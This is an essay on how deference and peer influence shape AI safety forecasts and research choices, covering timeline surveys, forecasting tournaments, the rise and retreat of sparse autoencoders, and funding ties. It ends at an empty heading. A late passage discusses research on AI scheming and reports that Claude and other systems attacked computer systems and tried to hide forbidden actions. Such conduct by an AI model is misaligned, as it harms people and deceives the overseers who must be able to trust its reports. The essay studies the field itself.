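People who work on AI safety often have to base plans on guesses about when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They call the first kind *AI timelines*. A funder who expects such AI within three years may turn down a project that needs five, so a mistake in a few influential forecasts could affect many decisions. Because these forecasts are dates and probabilities, changes of mind are easier to record here than in most research.

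Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves. They might be treating each other's views as independent impressions when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. If so, they were making the same mistake as Enke and Zimmermann's subjects, who averaged four numbers without correcting for the one computer's estimate that was included in all four.

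### Whose dates people borrow

That same month, Clarke tested the suspicion with a survey on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people discuss AI risk. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 people. Each named whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines, and could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

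The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four, or more. Clarke also tried scoring the answers, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order a little.

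Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three might feel that she had consulted three sources. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, the three would be worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25

independent opinions.

The survey can't show how much anyone deferred. Respondents chose to take part, and they ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide for themselves how closely they must have examined an argument before a view counted as their own. One reader suggested that people might claim to have an independent view because others admire independence, and might even believe the claim.

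One person who filled in the form suspected that their own answer was not fully independent. It had felt like a personal view, but they thought it was partly confusion, partly disagreement with other people's methods and partly beliefs picked up from the people around them. They had absorbed Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years, although they would have given both less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. This is only one person's account, but it is a reason to doubt that everyone who named themselves had reached their view independently.

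Cotra has since written that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, which study the capabilities and risks of AI systems. She thinks they understand the arguments as well as she does and have far more practical experience with the latest models. Anyone still using her 2022 date is relying on someone who now looks to these engineers for timelines.

It isn't clear whether deference makes people's AI timelines too short or too long. In an argument about what counts as a "short" timeline, one participant worried that people were copying forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon, which almost nobody had defended in public. The other thought copying made timelines too long, and had polled readers of an earlier post, whose independent impressions gave notably shorter timelines than the views they held after taking other people's opinions into account. Each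 blamed information cascades for the forecasts they disagreed with. The poll gives the second view better support, though the readers of one post may not resemble the wider field.

### How much weight a pioneer deserves

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and by 2022 he was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give his estimates no more weight than the estimates of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel worried that deference, direct or through cascades, had frightened some people, especially newcomers, more than the arguments justified. He based this on a general impression and some anecdotes.

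The case against Yudkowsky's estimates rested on his earlier forecasts. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a sudden breakthrough with little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

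Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. One reader objected that Garfinkel treated gradual AI progress as settled when alignment researchers still disagreed about it. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop the claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that people with cleaner records mostly had them because they had never made any big claims. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone who breaks new ground. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he would correct for that and still defer to him more than to almost anyone about which ideas to take seriously.

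Ngo also noticed a problem with judging people by their track records. Someone who reports an all-things-considered view will tend to look more accurate than someone who reports an independent impression, because the first view takes other people's opinions into account. Readers who follow whoever looks most accurate will therefore defer to people who are themselves deferring, and overlook the people who supply the ideas.

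Another, weaker argument of Ngo's was that the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything in the essay. The move would be good evidence if people had changed their minds after checking Yudkowsky's arguments or watching AI improve. But Garfinkel suspected that some had done so because they admired Yudkowsky, in which case their agreement adds nothing to what he had already said.

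Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, thought that Ngo underrated how much the probabilities themselves matter. A project to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity can save the long-term future only if AI does not destroy it anyway. If AI has a 50% chance of doing so, the project keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, which was Shah's rough guess at Yudkowsky's view, it keeps one ten-thousandth. A funder would value the project 5,000 times more highly on the first estimate than on the second.

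Ngo answered that nobody was proposing to adopt Yudkowsky's figures unchanged. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research project and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder could halve his figure to allow for overconfidence and give the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

That is about twice what the funder would get by ignoring him, and a factor of two seldom changes the decision when so much else about a grant is uncertain.

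Halving the probability would also remove most of the difference in Shah's example, because half of 99.99% is about 50%. So the two disagree largely about how much to correct for overconfidence. Anyone could measure a weather forecaster's overconfidence by checking how often it rained on the days when she gave a 90% chance of rain. But Yudkowsky has made only a few forecasts of this size, and the outcome of the one that matters here is not yet known.

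Open Philanthropy had faced the same difficulty when it first considered funding work on AI risk. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), Karnofsky concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the staff of Yudkowsky's institute, and time spent thinking about it was about the only credential available. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, but Clarke listed its staff and Yudkowsky's institute as separate clusters on timelines. That fits Ngo's distinction, since people can follow a pioneer in working on a question without adopting his answer.

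### Experts who barely moved

If people in this field readily deferred to each other, months of paid argument should have changed some minds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts, debated them in writing and could earn money by persuading others.

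Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Some participants blamed the format. One often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Another wondered whether belonging to a team had made both sides stubborn.

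Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely on distant questions because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. On this account, scarce feedback makes people cling to their own opinions rather than rely on their peers, as the second premise of the argument claims they do.

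Both could be true if people stick with the opinions of their own side. The same worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone who makes that mistake is responding to more worry than her peers feel, and may see less need to explain her view to people she thinks already share it.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI took part in eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

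The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If each median were one person's estimate, the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance moved towards the other estimate, would be 0.2 for the concerned group and below 0.001 for the sceptics. Percentage points exaggerate this contrast, because a sceptic would have to multiply her estimate many times over to move noticeably towards 25%. In log odds, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.03, compared with a typical 0.37 in laboratory experiments on advice.

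Even these small changes were partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate well. Many of the arguments were probably familiar before the project began, and people have no reason to change their minds when they hear an argument they already know. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly. Both projects therefore show how little committed people with opposing views persuade each other. They do not show how much a newcomer defers to a leading figure on her own side.

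Participants looked for questions, most of them with answers due by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts most. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the most likely explanation is informational influence, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something, but it doesn't rule out normative influence. Participants were predicting their own reactions and may have misjudged them. Still, people who had hardly changed their forecasts in response to their opponents expected to change them if their peers did.

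### Whether accuracy showed whom to trust

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares forecasters' beliefs about long-run risks with their accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy gave no guidance on whom to trust about the risk of catastrophe.

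Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did considerably better than a typical individual, which is a reason to pool many opinions rather than follow one person.

The correlation may be missing partly because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and that kind of noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so they were a poor test of who can foresee an upheaval.

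The questions about AI were different, because almost everyone underestimated how fast it would improve. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
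| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes give only a modest reason to put more trust in the experts, who worried more about AI. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But anybody who expected language models to improve quickly would have done better on all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence with a ratio between two and four. They are also evidence about how fast AI advances, and a person can be right about that but wrong about whether AI will be dangerous.

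More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Until then, a newcomer who wants to defer to whoever has the best record on AI risk can't use this tournament to find that person.

### Forecasts that moved

Although few participants persuaded each other, forecasts about AI have changed greatly. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period. Deference could have caused some of that change, but so could the visible improvement in AI. Timelines also shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023 in a survey of thousands of AI researchers, most of whom probably had little contact with the people in Clarke's survey. This suggests that shared evidence caused much of the change.

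It is also hard to tell why well-known forecasters revise their published forecasts. Since 2023, Kokotajlo, who expected advanced AI early, has moved his dates later, while Ege Erdil, who expected it late, has moved his earlier. They might have influenced each other or responded to the same news. Kokotajlo would have had to move his dates somewhat later even without news, because anyone who gives some probability to an early year has to move it elsewhere once that year passes without advanced AI.

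Kokotajlo's case shows how people can keep relying on someone else's forecast after that person has revised it. His median forecast for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was once 2027, the year he and his co-authors used in the title of their scenario *AI 2027*. His median moved to 2028 before they published the scenario in 2025. According to one co-author, changing the year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft.

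In 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 for a slightly different milestone, AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave it a 27% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2050. A reader who adopts 2027 from the title of *AI 2027* is deferring to a forecast that Kokotajlo no longer holds.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people shouldn't share single dates as forecasts. He argued in 2026 that when well-informed people disagree this much about AI timelines, everyone should spread their probability widely. His own 80% range ran from three years to a hundred, with a median of 2038. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that his median was still 2038 in August and that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

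Ord's advice is about what to believe, and forecasters who follow it make their forecasts less useful to other people if they don't say how they reached them. Suppose three forecasters independently arrive at medians of 2030, 2036 and 2051. Each then takes the other two into account, and all three announce 2039. A reader who sees three experts agree on 2039 will think the date is much better established than it is.

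One forecaster who discussed Ord's essay publishes something close to an independent impression to avoid starting a deference cascade. The forecaster's impression was that there was a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. After deferring to others, the forecaster had a slightly wider range and a later median. The forecaster added that the two views are hard to separate because even the independent one grew out of conversations with many people.

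People who will never study AI timelines might reasonably ask why they need their own opinion, since they take so much else on trust. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant replied that people check more for themselves than they realise. After finding mould on wet clothes a few times, for example, they learn not to leave things wet. Timelines also affect many people's decisions, in a field where a consensus is less likely than usual to be right. The participant had asked more than five people connected with funders about research on enhancing human intelligence, and all of them said it didn't matter because timelines were short. They may all have studied the evidence, but a funder's forecast can block a line of research whether or not the funder has done so.

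Better data may come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The panel answers new questions roughly every month. If it repeats questions often enough, analysts could run the test for excess movement on its members' forecasts. To trace any excess to influential colleagues, analysts would also need to know whom each member had been listening to.

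### A resignation that everyone heard about

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. The news spread far beyond the field, as did an estimate by his colleague Evan Hubinger that the risk of human extinction from AI was above 10%. The episode seems like a good opportunity to see whether one person's act can make a research community overreact.

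The AI newsletter Interconnects attributes the story's reach mostly to timing. People had issued similar warnings for years and few outsiders had noticed, but by that autumn a serious hacking incident involving OpenAI's models and several scientific breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive story, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. If this is right, Coxon's standing among researchers contributed little to the story's reach, so the case provides little evidence about deference to eminent people.

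Public attention is also a poor guide to what researchers came to believe. Interconnects says that a substantial group of employees at the leading AI companies, though perhaps not a majority, share Coxon's views. It also says that working at these companies, especially Anthropic, distorts people's sense of technical progress. These are one observer's impressions, and employees may have held the same beliefs in August. Hubinger's single estimate also can't show whether he had changed his mind. No published survey appears to have asked the same researchers for their estimates before and after the resignation, so nobody knows whether their beliefs changed or whether any change was too large.

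Coxon had worked inside the company and might have known things that others didn't, but the resignation alone was weak evidence of severe danger, because somebody at a large organisation is likely to resign in protest whether or not things are going badly. Suppose 3,000 people work at the leading companies, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of publicly resigning over safety if the danger is modest and a 0.2% chance if it is severe. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is then 95% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. Hearing that somebody has resigned should therefore multiply a listener's odds of severe danger by only about 1.05, even though each employee is twice as likely to resign when the danger is severe. The number of resignations would be more informative, as would any new facts that the person who left made public.

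A survey before and after the event would still not have separated Coxon's influence from that of the podcast and the rest of that month's news. Interconnects expected the episode to push people towards the extremes, with some enthusiasts for rapid progress dismissing safety concerns altogether. If other people became more worried at the same time, the two changes would partly cancel out in the average, so the survey would also have needed to track individual forecasts.

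## Peer influence on the choice of research directions in AI safety

An AI safety researcher who adopts someone else's research topic may spend five years on it, whereas she can replace a borrowed forecast the next month. Eminent life scientists seem to affect who enters their subfields, since outsiders published more there after such scientists died. Some people in AI safety think the field's leading figures have steered its work in a similar way.

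### An argument about following Yudkowsky

In 2016, the researcher Tsvi worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. When people asked him why, he gave a chain of reasoning about what kinds of agents are possible and how someone might set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (Tsvi, 2025), he wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". He still thinks the longer explanation is true and useful, but it was not his main reason.

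Tsvi considers Eliezer Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI, but thinks that deferring to him did harm. In Tsvi's view, because so many people deferred, they made the same mistake together, putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build artificial general intelligence.

Wei Dai, who had argued against Yudkowsky's strategy for years, replied that its errors had been obvious at the time. Yudkowsky had thought that a small team could win the race to build advanced AI while doing the extra work of making it safe. He had not worried enough that his attempt would inspire others to try, and he had expected faster progress on problems such as decision theory, which is still far from solved about 16 years later. Dai thought that anyone about to spend a career on AI risk could have studied these questions first. Tsvi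 answered that each of them was at least a career's work, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out.

Dai and Tsvi were partly arguing about different complaints. One was that people gave too much weight to strategists' opinions in general. Another was that they deferred to the wrong person. One reader took this to be Dai's point, and Dai did say that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but that people trusted him too much to choose a direction. The third was that people didn't say when they were deferring. Tsvi emphasised this one, and wrote that people could avoid the shared failure without deferring any less, as long as they were open about it.

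Each of these complaints can be true without the others. A student who hears thirty researchers explain why decision theory matters can't tell whether they reached that view independently or all took it from one person. If they took it from one person, she would be misled about how many independent judgements support it, even if they had chosen the right person to follow and given his view the right weight. Choosing the right person is also hard without feedback. In experiments by Almaatouq and colleagues, popularity was a weak guide to accuracy when participants saw no scores.

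Deference may have had little to do with the choice of technical research. Tsvi wishes he had also answered that decision theory seemed interesting and that he knew maths. A community full of people who know maths might have chosen technical research under any leader. Dai wondered whether being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky had founded played a part, but Tsvi said that the salary had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

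The thread contains a small example of how peer cues build on each other. Another reader defended Dai's first comment by arguing that its 31 points from 15 votes suggested people found it valuable. Dai doubted this because somebody had given the comment a strong upvote almost immediately, which put it on the site's front page, where others may have voted for it without reading the rest of the discussion.

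### What researchers say about the field

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three said the field had historically underrated public opinion and policy, which supports Tsvi's view of where the effort went. Four said people in the field did not think enough for themselves, and one suspected that many were deferring without realising it. McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, so these numbers don't show how many disagreed. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part.

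One expert, Holly Elmore, offered an explanation that does not depend on people following a leader. She thought people had persuaded themselves that the work they happened to enjoy was the best way to save the world. Another, Evan Hubinger, defended the institute's early theoretical research, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. If he is right, some of what now looks like overinvestment was sensible at the time.

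A 2024 survey asked about 125 alignment researchers what they thought and what they expected the rest of their community to think. Their expectations were wrong on several questions. They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making real progress before general AI arrives, and overestimated how many saw safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible. A researcher who deferred to what the field seemed to think on those questions would have adopted a view that most of the field did not hold.

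The researchers rated interpretability and model evaluations highest among research directions and theoretical approaches lowest, and they accurately predicted that their colleagues would do the same. This could mean that researchers follow each other, or only that they read the same papers. They also generally thought that existing research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the plausible approaches well.

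The survey's organisers suspected that researchers favoured evaluations and interpretability because both offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. That may be true, but the organisers run a group that pursues neglected approaches, which gives them a reason to favour this explanation.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Six of McLean's experts named *mechanistic interpretability* as a promising direction, the most for any direction, and two were against it. Researchers in this field try to explain what a model does from its internal parts, much as an engineer might work out what a program does from its compiled code. The history of one of the field's tools, the *sparse autoencoder*, is the best-documented case of AI safety researchers crowding into a direction and then partly leaving it.

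A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. Individual positions in these lists, or neurons, often seem to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to unpack them. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of fixed patterns,

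*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *n* is large but nearly all of the weights *f* are zero for any particular input. Training pushes it to rebuild *x* accurately from as few patterns as possible. Researchers hoped that each pattern *d* would turn out to be one concept that a person could recognise.

Interest in sparse autoencoders grew quickly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. By early 2025, they had been "the hot topic" of the field for a year and a half, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, although few studies had compared them rigorously with standard methods. Wiblin reported in September 2025 that mechanistic interpretability as a whole had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In a 2024 paper, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave some reasons for joining in: "Students need advisors.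 Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza" (quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*).

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the attention interpretability gets should depend on its track record and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He describes a poor track record. For example, one popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers.

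Hendrycks gives no data on whether leaders and funders caused the interest in interpretability, and a method can disappoint even if nobody adopted it out of deference. He also promotes a rival approach that he helped to develop. The best-known endorsement from Anthropic's leadership is an April 2025 essay in which its chief executive, Amodei, called for more work on interpretability. Google DeepMind had announced a month earlier that it was turning away from sparse autoencoders, so the essay can't explain why people had adopted them. Anthropic's earlier papers might, but the evidence in those papers may have persuaded people more than the company's reputation did.

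### What Google DeepMind tested

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders without knowing how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. In March 2025 the team reported the results of testing them on a practical task, detecting prompts from users who wanted to do harm.

The usual tool for this is a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of all of a model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team compared it with probes that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's patterns. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with disguises that were absent from the training prompts. The team had predicted that the autoencoder's probes would do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe built from a few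 real concepts should depend less on accidental features of the training examples.

Instead, the linear probe did better. It ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes using five or more of the autoencoder's patterns came close, but they lost more accuracy when the prompts changed. The autoencoder did help the team notice that their data was flawed because only the harmless examples contained questions.

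The team concluded that the field was probably somewhat overinvested in sparse autoencoders, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. But it still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models.

Sam Marks, who had worked on the exercise in which teams looked for a planted objective, objected that the test was a poor way to judge whether the method finds real concepts. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better probes. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that this test was only one reason he had changed his mind. Other attempts had also failed, he said, and if the method were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

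Two other studies support Nanda. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on many datasets and found that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent advantages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of those features. Researchers had been improving a score that could look respectable even when the method missed most of the features it was supposed to find. Louis and Dubova's simulated scientists had the same problem when they copied theories that fitted the data they had collected.

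### A reasonable bet that went on too long

Joining work on a new method can be sensible even if the method will probably fail. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of being ten times as useful as ordinary research and is otherwise worthless. The expected return on 100 units of effort is 0.2 × 10 × 100 = 200, compared with 100 from ordinary research.

But suppose that five units of effort would buy a test that shows whether the method works. If the field runs the test first and then puts the other 95 units wherever the result points, it can expect

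0.2 × 950 + 0.8 × 95 = 266.

So someone could have been right to back sparse autoencoders in 2023 but wrong to wait until late 2024 to compare them with simple methods. The numbers are invented, and Marks would say that no test this easy and decisive existed. But the DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion about its own work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says the team made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress with reconstruction scores instead of practical tasks.

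The investment looks too large for the evidence, but peer influence may not have caused it. A researcher with no colleagues might also prefer a score she can improve every week to a test she might fail. The field also changed course within about two years, with the reasons and objections made public. One would expect a slower change if people were ignoring evidence to follow leaders.

The retreat could itself have been an overreaction. Nanda helped found the field, and some people may have stopped working on sparse autoencoders because he did. The negative results were also not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind report and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper.

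### Ambitious and practical interpretability

Some researchers never accepted that the larger goal had failed. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that people who fix a model's behaviour without understanding it can't know when the fix will stop working. Gao also argues that this work does get feedback, because researchers can test an explanation by removing every part of the model that it leaves out and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. By late 2025, Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although they had to train special models.

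Several people who replied to Gao wanted the field to keep both approaches. One was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing different ones. If nobody knows which will work, a split like this protects the field against a mistake by either team.

The split has since narrowed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also moved away from trying to understand models fully, and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the move mostly to changes in AI. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and several models have misbehaved in ways that someone needs to investigate. If those are the real reasons, Anthropic and DeepMind made similar choices because they faced similar problems,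 but an outsider could not easily tell this apart from one team following the other.

Nick Cammarata, a founder of the field, has questioned the reason for building sparse autoencoders. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread the concept of a car across several neurons for dogs, and they published it as an example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that they misread it, that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. From a preliminary audit of a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction they can fire, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained.

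Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, hundreds of people built on the same example, which two people had misinterpreted. They need not have been deferring to those two, since anyone could read the published circuit and most readers presumably found it convincing. They also had other evidence, such as the rater's score in *Towards Monosemanticity* of 0 out of 14 for the interpretability of the median neuron in a small language model, though Cammarata thinks better tools and newer models would change such scores. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) gives more detailed evidence for his view, but Cammarata is one of its authors and all of them work at the same company, Goodfire.

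### A comparison with talking apes

In the 1970s, several teams taught chimpanzees to sign and reported that the animals were learning language. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, then studied his own video recordings and concluded that his chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly imitated its trainers. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn that research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could repeat the mistakes of that period.

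"Lessons from a Chimp" criticises research on AI scheming partly on social grounds. In a passage that Transformer quotes, it says the papers reporting scheming come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that already expected powerful AI soon. People worried about rogue AI may see it too readily, and their nearest colleagues are unlikely to correct them because they share the worry.

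The comparison with the ape researchers identifies a risk, but a small group can also be right. AI researchers can check each other more easily than the ape researchers could, because anyone with access to a model can run the same test a thousand times with different wording. The evidence has also grown since 2025. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Confirming that these things happened doesn't require a sympathetic observer. Researchers can still easily read too much into why a model did them, and the ape researchers were divided over the same question about apes.

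### Money and friendship

Many people in AI safety who might disagree with each other depend on the same donors. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Programmes that train new alignment researchers get much of their money from a small circle of similar donors. The evaluator METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from another funder in that circle.

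Friendships in AI safety overlap with funding relationships. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live with, date and work alongside each other, which saves time. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said that he has to vet strangers, while someone he already knows is "just so much easier". In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed reasons that researchers outside universities had given for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

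Transformer concludes that research is concentrated in a few clusters instead of being spread more widely. The article doesn't measure this, and the $205 million means little unless we know how much everyone else spends. Grants also can't fully explain the popularity of sparse autoencoders, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for much of the work on them themselves.

A funder could influence even people who never apply for a grant, because its choices show them what important people value. In a companion to the survey of alignment researchers, about 250 active effective altruists expected their community to rate AI risk as the most promising cause, but themselves rated global health and animal welfare higher. The organisers suggested that people had mistaken the main funder's priorities for the community's. A researcher with much larger surveys disputed the result, because the most involved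 members in those surveys put AI risk near the top. However, the companion survey asked how promising each cause was, while the larger surveys asked how much money each should get.

### How different causes produce the same crowd

Counting the researchers or papers on a topic doesn't show why people chose it. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers work on one topic. A funder might have offered 60 grants for it, or all 100 might have read the same result and 60 found it convincing. Or ten might have chosen for themselves, with six picking the topic, while each of the other 90 copied a randomly chosen colleague who had already decided. On average, that also leaves 60 people on the topic. Asking researchers for their reasons doesn't settle the question either, because someone can have a good argument for a choice he mostly copied, as Tsvi did.

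The histories differ in what would make people leave:

| Why people are there | The money goes elsewhere | An unknown team publishes a strong negative result | A famous researcher leaves without giving a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared funder | They leave | They stay until the funder reacts | They stay unless the funder reacts |
| Shared evidence | They stay if they can afford to | They leave | Most stay |
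| Copying | They stay while their colleagues do | They stay until prominent colleagues react | They leave |

The causes of peer influence reinforce each other. A funder may back a topic because respected researchers chose it, and the grants then pay for results that persuade others. The field's small size makes this worse. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 people work full-time on practical interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has eight authors, so if all of them count towards that total, one team's decision determines what 13% to 27% of that workforce does before anyone else follows it.

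The retreat from sparse autoencoders doesn't show whether researchers were responding to the negative results or following a well-known team that left, because both were made public in the same announcement. The renewed interest in neurons might be more informative. Cammarata published his evidence in October 2026. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Researchers who switched to studying neurons between the two publications could hardly have been following that report, although they may still have been following Cammarata.

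## Ways to protect independent judgement and what they cost

If Google DeepMind had released its negative results on sparse autoencoders a month before announcing that it was moving on to other work, other researchers would have had to interpret the results for themselves before learning what a famous team had concluded. The delay would probably have done little harm, though people might have guessed the team's decision anyway. Several other remedies also separate evidence from well-known people's opinions of it. Others reward careful thought about questions nobody can check, or are meant to make more questions checkable.

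### Keeping judgements separate

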